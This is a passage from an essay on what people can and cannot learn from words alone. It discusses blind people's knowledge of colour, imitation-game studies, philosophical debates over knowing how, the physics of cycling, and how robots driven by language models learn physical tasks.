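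The friend can know that the contractions came every three minutes as well as he knows when the train leaves, because both depend only on her honesty and memory. His idea of how the contractions felt also depends on what he has felt before and how well he combines those feelings, and he has few ways of checking the result. If he had never felt any pain, he could still learn the timing and the word "gripping", but he would have nothing to use as a sample. Cath thinks that people who lack a whole sense are probably in this position with the experiences that sense provides. On this view, someone blind from birth can have only bronze knowledge of what it is like to see red, though research with blind adults can show how much that includes.

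## What blind people and other outsiders learn from talk

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone blind from birth might hear that marigolds are yellow and repeat it correctly, but still suppose that yellow is a texture. Early educational psychologists similarly thought that blind people's words about light and colour were empty, and called them "verbalisms". Since the 1970s, experimenters have asked people blind from birth many questions about vision, and most of the answers are much better than Locke would have expected.

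### "Look" and "see"

In the early 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old, for their book *Language and Experience* (1985). *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes some of their findings. Kelli held out her hands when someone told her to look, and hid an object in her pocket when someone asked her to make sure that her mother couldn't see it. So she seems to have understood "look" as exploring with the hands when it applied to her, while knowing that her mother could find things out in another way. She also knew that colour belongs to physical things, and that sighted people could perceive it but she could not.

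Nobody had to explain this to her. Landau and Gleitman suggested that children, blind or sighted, learn words like "look" and "see" partly from grammar. People say "look at the dog" but not "see at the dog", and "I see that it's raining" but not "I look that it's raining". A child who notices these patterns can work out that looking is something people do and that seeing can give them knowledge. The child is learning from talk, but not from testimony in the usual sense, because she isn't taking anyone's word for anything.

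Bedny and colleagues tested how much of this knowledge adults have. They asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, from 1 to 7. Each person rated about two thousand pairs, which took six to eight hours over several weeks. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers included fake verbs made from vegetable names, such as "to carrot" and "to potato". They also collected ratings from 266 other sighted people for comparison.

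For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the blind group's average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the comparison group's, while the first sighted group's had a correlation of 0.84. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) For verbs of light, such as "glow" and "sparkle", the correlations were 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the first sighted group. Both groups separated brief looks from long ones. They also arranged the verbs of light by brightness and steadiness, so that "flash" was like "blaze" in brightness and like "twinkle" in steadiness.

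Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that the blind participants knew only which words tend to occur together, because similarity ratings of this kind also predict how people do on other tasks, and because blind people use and define the words sensibly. A blind woman who defined "notice" for Landau and Gleitman remarked that a person could sit in a rocking chair without noticing its colour. But the verbs are a fairly easy test of Locke's claim, because touches and sounds can also be brief or long, strong or weak, steady or intermittent. Someone who has never seen a light has therefore felt or heard most of the contrasts that separate a flash from a glow.

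A blind person may even think of seeing partly in terms of touch, as Kelli did. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) reports that hand position affected memory for phrases containing "to see" in blind people but not in sighted people. Blind people also seem less sure of the details of other people's sight. In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing* (2020), 18 blind and 18 sighted people judged what an observer could tell about someone. Both groups knew that hair colour is easier to make out than eye colour, and that it helps to be close and have time. But the blind participants' judgements about vision varied more from person to person.

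### The colour wheel

Colour is a harder test, because nothing people touch or hear resembles it. In the 1970s Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people to judge how similar the colours were in each of the 36 pairs that nine colour names can form. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling turns such judgements into a map on which similar items lie close together. The judgements of 14 sighted adults produced a circle, running from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. Those of six adults blind from birth produced only two clusters, one of warm colours and one of cool colours.

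Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, got a different result with a larger group. She tested 16 students blind since birth or early infancy, 16 who had lost their sight later and 16 who could see. All three groups produced a colour wheel, although the early-blind group swapped gold with yellow and purple with violet. The early-blind students also differed much more from one another. The sighted group's wheel accounted for over half of the variation in every sighted student's rankings, but the early-blind group's wheel did so for only seven of the 16 early-blind students.

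Most of the early-blind students had not simply memorised the order of the rainbow. Ten said they had not thought of any such sequence, and their wheel was as good as that of the five who had. They told Marmor they had learned about colours mainly from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from talk about how to dress to please sighted people.

In Shepard and Cooper's *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Later papers sometimes overstate this study's findings by citing it as evidence that blind and sighted people have the same knowledge of colour similarity. According to Bedny and colleagues, a 2018 study by Armin Saysani and colleagues is also consistent with mixed results, in which some blind adults reproduce the colour wheel and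 others make judgements far from it. So talk can teach someone how colours are related, but much less dependably than sight can.

When colour-blind participants in Shepard and Cooper's study judged colour names, their answers produced the normal colour wheel, but when they judged the colours themselves, the wheel collapsed along the line from red to green. They knew from language that red and green are very different, although the two looked alike to them. Another participant, a rod monochromat, had no normal colour vision and so was in a position rather like Mary's in her black-and-white room. This person still ranked the names in a roughly normal way.

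Blind people also learn what others associate with colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match colour names with musical tones. Blind people's choices resembled those of sighted people, except that the blind people did not distinguish red from green. Such associations can come from ordinary language. *Learning about color from language* (2025) shows that word co-occurrence, especially in fiction, predicts the adjectives that both blind and sighted English speakers associate with colours.

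Someone could know where every colour sits on the colour wheel without knowing how any of them looks. Suppose nine colours are evenly spaced around a circle. Rotating or flipping the ring of names matches names to the wrong colours but keeps the distances between names the same. There are 18 possible arrangements, including the right one, and similarity judgements cannot show which it is. Real colours are not evenly spaced, so a detailed enough account of their relations might rule out most of the wrong arrangements. But this would help only people who already had some colour experiences to match with the names, as Hume's man did with his shades of blue.

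Marmor similarly thought that if the early-blind students gained sight, they would not be able to point to the things that colour names apply to. They might work out some of the names, but only by finding objects whose colours they had heard about, such as grass.

### The colours of animals

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. They asked each person to sort cards bearing the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. Sighted participants also described their piles. To measure how easily each feature can be put into words, the researchers calculated how likely two words picked at random from these descriptions were to be the same.

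| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sortings | Chance that two of the sighted group's words match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people most about animals' shape and least about their colour, and no blind participant sorted animals by colour in the way that sighted people did. Yet colour was easier to describe. Sighted people needed only a word or two for their colour piles, such as "white" for polar bears, sheep and swans, and they nearly all used the same words, while their descriptions of shape were long and vague. This suggests that blind people don't learn what animals look like by remembering descriptions, because if they did, they should do best on the features that are easiest to describe.

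Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can conclude that it has wings and feathers without hearing anyone describe one. This works well for shape and texture but badly for colour, since polar bears, sheep and swans have little in common except being white.

The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 45 per cent said that rhinos do, which someone might infer from knowing only that both are land mammals. When Kim and colleagues asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Fifty-five per cent of the blind participants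 said correctly that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said that sharks have skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

Locke's own theory suggests another explanation. A blind person has felt round things, so "round" calls up the same sort of memory for her as for anyone else. But when she hears that polar bears are white, she can only store a link between two words, which is easier to forget. Kim and colleagues reply that blind people do learn a good deal about colour, but accept that their results cannot fully rule out this explanation. The reply is not very strong, since learning how nine colours are related is a smaller task than memorising the colours of dozens of animals.

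People may also rarely mention the colours of animals, even though they easily could. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) replied with an analysis of large collections of text and concluded that sighted people's language is not much help in learning the typical colours of animals. Speakers have little reason to tell each other that polar bears are white, and are more likely to mention a colour when it is unusual. A model that learned from word frequencies might therefore give green as the typical colour of bananas, and some smaller language models do make this mistake.

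These explanations are compatible and work best together. If nobody mentions an animal's colour and its kind does not reveal it, a blind person has no way to learn it. The yellow of school buses is as arbitrary as the white of swans, and no blind person could infer it from what a bus is, yet most blind Americans know it. Evidently people can learn the colours of things by memorising testimony, if they hear about them often enough.

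People can also know the colour of something without making use of that knowledge. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) summarises a 2007 study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Sighted people can hardly think of a banana without thinking of yellow, while many blind people seem to know its colour as a separate fact that they can recall when asked.

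### Knowing why things have their colours

In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and two colleagues asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults how likely two objects of the same kind, such as two lemons or two cars, were to be the same colour. Both groups thought that natural things like lemons would usually match and that cars often would not. They also knew that stop signs, unlike many manufactured objects, share a colour because they have to be recognisable. The two groups answered in nearly identical patterns about objects the researchers had invented, which nobody could have heard described. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports the researchers' view that people who live in the same culture develop similar intuitive theories of colour whether or not they can see.

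Experiments suggest that blind people can understand color well even when they don't know the colors of particular things. Marina Bedny told the National Eye Institute (2021) that people since Locke have supposed nearly the opposite, that a blind person could learn arbitrary facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would miss any deeper understanding. Only about half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, compared with all of the sighted ones, but they understood just as well why two bananas are likely to be the same color. Eleanor was in the reverse position after her friend told her that eating meat is wrong, because she had the answer without the reasons.

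Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, extended this to the number of colours an object has. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults about 60 manufactured objects, in pairs of similar shape. Each pair matched an object that had a reason to be colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, with one that did not, such as an instruction manual. Both groups estimated that the first kind had more colours. The blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. When asked to explain an answer, one sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

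Hauptman and colleagues found weaker agreement about how much more colourful one member of each pair was than the other. The judgements of two sighted groups had a correlation of 0.86, but those of blind and sighted people only 0.51. People can use a theory of what colours are for to infer that a book of fairy tales has more colours than a manual, but the theory is a poor guide to how many more.

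Blind people who disagree with sighted people do not always know less. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025), Hauptman, Bedny and two colleagues asked blind and sighted people to compare words such as "crow" and "dove". The two groups agreed less about birds than about anything else they compared. Sighted people in industrial societies tend to compare birds by how they look. Experts, and people who live closer to nature, pay more attention to how animals behave and where they live, so a sighted city-dweller's judgements are not necessarily the right standard.

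### Where the brain stores colour knowledge

Blind and sighted people may draw on different kinds of knowledge even when they give the same answer about a colour. Young (2019), in *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?*, describes a brain-imaging study of ideas such as "red" and "justice". Different regions processed the two ideas in sighted people, but in people born blind, the region that processes abstract ideas like justice also processed red.

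In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Xiaoying Wang and colleagues compared how the brains of blind and sighted people represent knowledge of the colours of objects. Some regions supported this knowledge only in sighted people, but another, towards the front of the left temporal lobe, supported it in both groups. Wang and colleagues concluded that the brain has at least two stores of knowledge about objects, one that comes from the senses and one that comes from language and reasoning. On this account, sighted people have the same kind of colour knowledge as blind people, as well as a kind that comes from sight.

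Recent work suggests that the two stores are closely connected. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025) reports that knowledge of objects' colours in the visual part of the human brain depends on a connection with the language system. Yet Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, found such knowledge in monkeys, which have no developed language system. Remembering what colour things are therefore doesn't always require language, even if human brains rely on it.

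None of this shows how red seems to a blind person who thinks about it, if it seems like anything. Asking blind people is a better way to find out. *Non-visual colour* (2025) reports interviews with totally blind people and one person who sees no colour. They all knew a lot about colours and had favourites. Those who had once seen colours could remember and sometimes picture them. For those who never had, colour was more abstract and not very important in their personal lives. It mattered to them mainly because it helped them get around and talk with sighted people.

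### Imitation games

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied how much people can learn through talk alone about a practice or experience they do not share. They call fluency in the language of a practice "interactional expertise" when someone gains it by talking with practitioners, without practising it themselves. To test for it, they adapted the imitation game, which Alan Turing had proposed as a test for machines. A judge from a particular group types questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and answers naturally and one who pretends to belong. The judge then has to decide which is the pretender.

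In experiments that Collins, Evans and colleagues published in 2006, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges with normal colour vision could not reliably pick them out. When people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, pretended to have it, judges with perfect pitch usually caught them. Neither group had the experience it described, but colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colours, whereas few people have spent much time among those with perfect pitch. Bluffing alone does not explain the colour-blind participants' success, since people without perfect pitch could have bluffed too.

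The result is less striking than it may sound, because most colour-blind people see some colours and confuse others. They have colour experiences to build on, so they are more like Hume's man than like Mary. A person blind from birth would find the game harder, and a judge who asked about the colours of animals might well catch her. The game also tests only what people say in typed conversation, so a colour-blind person who passed as a colour perceiver would still fail a standard colour vision test.

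Collins tried the game himself as an outsider to physics. From the mid-1990s onwards, he had spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) traces the idea of interactional expertise partly to this fieldwork, where he found he could talk physics with them. In one text he challenged readers to work out what he should say next in a conversation with a physicist. If they could, he wrote, perhaps his long stay had not been necessary. He asked physicists, for example, what configuration an interferometer, the instrument they use to detect the waves, had been running in.

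For the test, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field both answered them. Nine other specialists then read the two sets of answers. Seven could not tell which set was the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist. Collins had no access to books or colleagues, and some questions required him to reason about situations he had not met before, so he could not have relied on memorised answers alone.

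One test with a single, unusually well-prepared outsider cannot show how common this ability is. The result does fit the experience of scientists who change fields. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes astrophysicists who fitted into the gravitational-wave community by learning to discuss its physics, while still contributing knowledge from their old field. Collins had no previous field of physics to draw on. He could discuss how to run an interferometer, but the judges did not test whether he could run one.

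## Bodily skill and verbal instruction

Whether Collins could have learned to run an interferometer from talk alone depends partly on what kind of knowledge that skill requires. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether knowing how to do something is just knowing facts. If it is, a person should be able to learn a skill from good enough instructions.

### Knowing how and knowing that

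Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. Kremer explains in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* that Ryle was attacking the doctrine that people act intelligently only because they consider propositions while they act. Ryle objected that considering a proposition is itself something people can do well or badly. If doing anything well required considering a rule first, then considering that rule well would require considering another, and nobody could ever start.

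The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives Carl Ginet's reply to the regress argument. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without telling himself that this will open it, yet he is using his knowledge that it will. People can therefore act on a fact without first considering it, and the regress does not start.

Ryle also thought that no one could make a stupid player clever just by telling him truths. In his view, people learn a fact fairly suddenly but a skill gradually: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." On this view, a swimming lesson given entirely in words can teach a beginner facts about swimming, but she needs practice to learn to swim.

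Know-how cannot be quite the same as ability, though many readers take Ryle to mean that it is. Katherine Hawley gives an example in which Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the packet without noticing, and the tapping infuriates him. She is able to annoy him but does not know how to, apparently because she cannot do it intentionally.

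In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view Ryle had attacked, now called intellectualism. They began with grammar. Someone who knows what to do in an emergency knows a fact that answers the question "What should I do?" "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" looks like the same kind of sentence, so it should mean that Hannah knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. Critics have replied that not all languages work like English. French speakers, for example, say *Pierre sait nager*, literally "Pierre knows to swim", with no word for "how".

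An obvious objection is that people can know such a fact without having the skill. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone doing the crawl and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." He believes her, and she is right, but he still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore added the condition that Hannah must think of the way of riding "under a practical mode of presentation" (quoted in Bzdak 2008, *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*).

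The idea behind this phrase is that people can think of the same thing in different ways, and the difference affects what they do. Peet, in *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, imagines that Bill sees his own reflection without recognising himself. Bill believes that the man he sees will win a race, but does not yet expect to win himself. Similarly, the beginner thinks of the crawl as something he can see, while a swimmer thinks of it as something to do. Carlotta Pavese compares thinking of an action practically to having a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the machine can already carry out. To think of the crawl practically, a person must be able to perform each of its parts and combine them.

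Some philosophers suspect that requiring the learner to know the fact in a practical way just brings back Ryle's know-how under another name. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this condition cannot solve the problem of the beginner who knows the fact and cannot swim. Whether or not Glick is right, the condition changes what intellectualism predicts. Without it, believing the instructor should be enough to make the beginner a swimmer, whereas the condition allows that he can learn the fact from her but may need practice before he knows it in the practical way. Ryle would also expect him to need practice, so the beginner's failure to swim after a lecture does not show whether Ryle or the intellectualists are right.

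### Can one person tell another how?

Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, uses testimony to argue against intellectualism. He compares two inferences. If Bill knows how Obama will govern and tells Hannah, then Hannah knows how Obama will govern, as long as she understands Bill and has no reason to doubt him. But if Bill knows how to ride a bicycle and tells Hannah how, it does not follow that she knows how to ride one, even if she understands and trusts him. The argument runs roughly as follows:

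1. Knowledge of facts, including facts about who, when and where, passes easily from person to person by testimony.
2. Know-how does not.
3. If know-how were knowledge of a fact, it should pass as easily as other knowledge of facts.
4. So know-how is not knowledge of a fact.

J. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard give a similar example. David, an expert guitarist, describes to Roger every finger movement in his signature riff. Roger may come to know that this is the way to play it, but he still can't play it.

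Intellectualists can reject the third step, because some knowledge of facts is also hard to pass on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who saw a murder with someone who heard about it from the prosecutor. Both may know who did it, but the witness knows it in a way that no report can convey. Many philosophers think that knowing what an experience is like is also knowing a fact, and this is even harder to convey. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the disputed notion of knowing something practically.

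In *Intellectualism and Testimony*, Cath tries to do without that notion. On his account, what Hannah needs to know is that she could ride in a certain way in her normal physical state, meaning her state now rather than after weeks of training. This is false, since she has never practised, and Bill cannot know something false, so he does not have the knowledge that Hannah wants. He knows that he could ride in that way himself. He can tell her this, and she can believe him, but she would be learning a fact about Bill rather than about herself.

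Cath's reply also explains why telling often works. If Bill tells Hannah that a door opens when she enters 4359 and pulls the handle up, she immediately knows how to open it. She can already press buttons and pull handles, so it was true before he spoke that she could open the door that way.

But the reply does not seem to go far enough. In another example of Glick's, a skilled swimmer loses her memory and forgets how to swim, although nothing else about her body has changed. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her, truly, that she can swim like that in her present physical state. She believes it, but she would still drown. She knows the fact that Hannah lacked, so knowing how to swim seems to take more than knowing that fact.

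Poston accepts that some instructions work. In his example, John, an expert fisherman, asks Sam how to tie a knot called the Bimini Twist and can tie it once Sam has told him. Poston says that John learns only how one ought to tie it, and that his existing skill with knots enables him to do so. Peet responds with the example of a man who has never tied a knot and barely knows what one is. Someone tells him to fold a string over itself, pass the end under the loop and pull. If he can keep these steps in mind, he now knows how to tie an overhand knot, even though he had no skill at knots. He must already be able to handle string, but Peet points out that nearly everything people learn builds on something they could already do.

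Peet goes further and argues that Hannah would know how to ride if she fully understood a detailed enough explanation. In his view, the inference about bicycles looks bad only because listeners rarely understand such explanations. Many of these explanations involve concepts for sensations of balance and movement, and people normally acquire those concepts by practising. Similarly, a music teacher's instruction can begin to make sense to students only after they have spent weeks trying to follow it.

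This is a good description of how people learn from teachers, but it supports much of Poston's position. If Hannah has to practise before she can understand what Bill says, his words do not replace the practice. Poston also points out that a few easy cases are compatible with his general claim that know-how is harder to pass on than facts. Pavese's comparison with a program suggests why. Instructions work when they break a task into steps that the learner can already perform and combine. The door code does this for almost everyone, and the description of the guitar riff does it for another expert guitarist, though not for Roger.

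### Learning from people without taking their word

Hawley (2010), in *Testimony and Knowing How*, asks whether there is such a thing as testimonial know-how. People learn a great deal from conversation in ways other than simply accepting what someone says as true. Kotzee (2016), in *Learning How*, lists the ways Hawley describes of learning how to do something from another person. A teacher may describe the method, explain how she does it herself, or give orders such as "do this, then that". The learner may overhear her telling someone else, copy her demonstration, watch her without her knowledge, or work out the right method by watching her try and fail.

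Few of these ways of learning from other people resemble being told a train time. An order is neither true nor false, so there is nothing in it to believe, and someone who learns from another person's failure is not relying on that person's competence. Hawley doubts that there is a sharp line between skills that can be taught in words alone and skills that need a demonstration. Whether words are enough in a given case depends on both people's vocabulary, background knowledge and resourcefulness, and on how much time they have.

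Peet defends the idea that some know-how is truly testimonial with two versions of a case. In the first, Sally, a tourist, wants to find the house of a composer she admires. Mark tells her it is the red house on Bond Street, and she now knows how to find it. In the second, Mark has no idea where the composer lived and sends her to a pretty red house as a trick, but by chance it is the right one. Sally would get there, but Peet thinks she does not know how to find the house. Since the only difference is whether Mark is a reliable source, her know-how in the first version depends on his reliability, as ordinary testimonial knowledge does.

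Not everyone agrees that a bad source rules out know-how. In Cath's example, Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a book whose author deliberately filled it with false instructions. In Charlie's copy alone, a printing error has replaced the light bulb instructions with ones that happen to be correct. Cath thinks Charlie knows how to change a bulb, but others are unsure or disagree.

In *Social Epistemology and Knowing-How*, Cath uses an idea of Hawley's to explain why the source of a person's knowledge might matter less for know-how. People often look for someone with know-how because they want a job done, as when they call a plumber. They care whether she will succeed, not how she came by her beliefs about pipes. It is fair to ask a housemate how she knows there is milk in the fridge, but if she says she can juggle and then juggles for a minute, it hardly matters who taught her.

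Testimony about skill avoids some of the difficulties with testimony about beauty and morality. A novice can often see that a leak has stopped, even if he could not have stopped it, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check a verdict on a film. But observers can still misjudge skill. Cath reports Hawley's discussion of a study in which orchestras selected significantly more women after making auditions anonymous. The earlier panels had apparently misjudged how well the women played, despite hearing them.

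### What a cyclist does

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the bicycle in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) to show that people can follow rules they do not know. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle curves that way, and the rider feels a push to the left, like a passenger in a car going round a bend. This push counteracts the fall. Polanyi added that, for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed.

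A short calculation shows what his rule requires. For a rider leaning at an angle θ and moving at a speed v, the push balances the pull of gravity when the radius of the curve is

r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose that she is leaning two degrees to the right. At 3 metres per second, a slow riding pace, she needs a curve with a radius of about 26 metres. If her wheels touch the ground a metre apart, she must turn the front one by about two degrees. At twice that speed the radius is about 105 metres, and half a degree is enough. This only stops her from leaning further. To come upright she must steer a little more sharply than that, and then straighten the wheel again before she falls to the other side.

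To turn a bicycle right, a rider first steers slightly to the left. The wheels move left from under her, so she begins to lean right, and she then steers right to follow the lean. This is called countersteering, and most people who do it don't know that they do. Wilbur Wright, who built bicycles before he built aeroplanes, reportedly asked dozens of riders how they turned and found none who described it correctly at the first attempt.

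People who catch balls make a similar mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that their eyes jump ahead of the ball, although they believe that they watch it all the way. Critics of intellectualism conclude that catchers lack the belief that the theory says they need. Intellectualists reply that people can show a belief through what they do, and that someone who reliably catches balls this way believes in some sense that it works. This reply saves the theory, but the catcher could not pass on such a belief by telling, and if she told a child what she thinks she does, her instructions would be false.

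A teacher who knew the physics could do better, but Polanyi's rule would not enable Hannah to ride. She has no dial showing her speed and angle, and she has to feel a lean of two degrees before she can respond to it. The rule also specifies a curve, but she needs to apply a certain pressure with her hands at a certain moment. Above all, she has very little time. If we treat Hannah and her bicycle as a weight one metre above the road, a lean of two degrees grows to about twenty within a second unless she corrects it.

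Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), argues that this limit lies in human bodies and not in the rule. If bicycles fell slowly enough, people could balance by consulting written instructions, as they do when assembling a bookcase. With gravity 10,000 times weaker, Hannah's fall would take more than a minute and a half. Abell similarly argued that a reader with a vastly better memory and imagination might appreciate Gentileschi's painting from a list of coloured points. Neither argument helps people who actually have to ride or read, but both suggest that words fail here because people are limited in how they can use them, and not because something cannot be put into words.

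Knowing the relevant fact can be of little help in learning a bodily skill. Friends of the engineer Destin Sandlin built a bicycle whose front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebars right. The difference can be explained in one sentence, and Sandlin fully understood it, but he reported in a 2015 video that he had needed about eight months of short daily practice to ride the bicycle.

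People can also improve a skill through practice they do not remember. After surgeons removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy, a patient known as HM could no longer form new memories of facts or events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still improved over ten trials at tracing the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror. Many philosophers and psychologists take this as evidence that skill and knowledge of facts depend on separate systems in the brain. Practice improved his control of his hand, but someone had to tell him what the task was before each session, and he could not have done it intentionally without being told.

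### Lasers, stone tools and putting

Experiments and field studies can show more precisely what instructions leave out. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists, most of them in Britain, whose laboratories were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser developed by a Canadian defence laboratory. None had built a working laser from published papers alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with someone who already had one running, and information from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

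This supports Ryle less strongly than it seems to, even though the builders were trained physicists reading papers by other physicists. The study is small and based on interviews, and some of the silence was deliberate. One scientist told Collins that he always told the truth but not the whole truth. Other details were missing because nobody yet knew that they mattered. For instance, the wire from the capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short. People who copied a working laser got this right without realising it, while people who worked from a circuit diagram could easily make the wire too long. Once somebody had noticed the problem, they could explain the solution in one sentence. So the laboratories needed personal contact partly because the papers were incomplete, which is a different obstacle from the one that stops Hannah riding the bicycle.

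Thomas Morgan and colleagues tested the value of words directly in *Experimental Evidence for the Co-Evolution of Hominin Tool-Making Teaching and Language* (2015). They asked 184 adults to make sharp flakes by striking one stone with another, as human ancestors did about 2.5 million years ago. The participants passed the skill along chains, each learning from the one before, under one of five conditions:

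- In reverse engineering, learners saw only the finished flakes and had to work out how to make them.
- In imitation, they could also watch a tutor at work.
- In basic teaching, the tutor could slow down, show the stone from a better angle or adjust the learner's grip.
- In gestural teaching, tutor and learner could also use gestures.
- In verbal teaching, they could also talk.

Across six measures of performance, learners making stone flakes did better when someone taught them, and best when the tutor could talk. Watching a tutor gave no clear advantage over studying finished flakes. This counts against the idea that bodily skills are passed on mainly by silent imitation. To make a flake, a learner must strike near the edge of the stone at a suitable angle. They can watch many blows without noticing that the angle matters, but a tutor can tell them that it does.

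But nobody in the experiment learned from words alone, because the learners in the verbal group also watched, gestured and handled the stones. A sixth group, with written instructions and no tutor, would have tested Poston's claim more closely. The experiment does show that words can greatly improve practice by directing a learner's attention to the right feature of what he is doing.

Putting a skill into words can also make a skilled person worse at it. In *Overthinking Skilled Motor Performance* (2008), Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson asked 80 golfers to putt until they had holed three balls in a row. Half then spent five minutes describing in detail how they had putted, while the rest did an unrelated verbal task. When they repeated the putting task, the more skilled golfers who had described their putting needed about twice as many attempts as equally skilled golfers who had not.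 Describing it made little difference to the less skilled golfers.

Kotzee discusses the famous and seemingly similar case of Chuck Knoblauch, an outstanding second baseman for the New York Yankees. Knoblauch began to think about the mechanics of his throw and afterwards often threw wildly, once hitting a spectator in the face. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took this to show that experts do not act on thoughts about what they are doing. John McDowell replied that it shows only that a baseball player should keep his mind on the ball. The golf study fits McDowell's reply at least as well as Dreyfus's conclusion. The golfers could describe their putting, and it got worse when they returned to it afterwards. Their descriptions might still have helped a beginner.

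If the harm comes from thinking about one's own movements, teachers should be able to avoid it by wording their instructions differently. In 1998 Gabriele Wulf and colleagues had people learn to swing from side to side on a ski simulator. They told some to concentrate on pushing with their feet and others on pushing the wheels directly under their feet. The movement was the same, but the learners who thought about the wheels did better. Many later studies found a similar advantage for instructions about the effect of a movement, and coaches have widely adopted the advice.

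The evidence has become less secure since then. A large meta-analysis in 2021 supported the advantage, but in 2024 Brad McKay and colleagues analysed the literature again in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus* and concluded that researchers had published favourable results much more readily than unfavourable ones. After they corrected for this, little sign of a benefit remained. A well-chosen instruction may still help a particular learner, but there is no good reason to think that replacing "push with your feet" with "push the wheels" reliably makes people more skilful.

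### Robots that take instructions

Robots now also show the difference between stating a plan in words and controlling movement. A language model asked how to clear a table can list sensible steps, because people have written many such lists. The list does not specify how far to open a gripper or how hard to hold a wet glass. Engineers therefore usually combine a language model with a system that turns camera images and short commands into movements. They train that system on recordings of robots in action, often operated remotely by a person.

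The American company Physical Intelligence described a model of this kind, called π0.5, in April 2025. It first produces the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the motor commands to carry it out. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, as well as data from other robots and the internet. Robots using the model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside the training data, though they still made mistakes. Some of the training data came from people talking a robot through a task one step at a time. These instructions improved the model's choice of steps, but people could give them only because the robot could already perform each step, as Hannah could already press the buttons on the door.

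Robots have needed demonstrations or trials to learn the movements themselves. In March 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics model could learn some new short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. In November Physical Intelligence reported that its model π*0.6 had learned from its own attempts and from people who stepped in to correct it. This training, rather than fuller descriptions of the movements, more than doubled the amount of work the robots completed in a given time on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso.

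Language models have struggled to plan physical tasks as well as to carry them out. In October 2025 the company Andon Labs published *Butter-Bench*, a test in which a language model directs a simple wheeled robot around a building on errands such as fetching butter. The robot already had working controls for driving, so the test needed almost no dexterity. The best model of the time completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people who controlled the same robot completed 95 per cent on average. The models had most trouble planning routes of several steps and handling social details, such as waiting for someone to confirm they had taken the butter.

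## Whether embodied experience falls under the same limit

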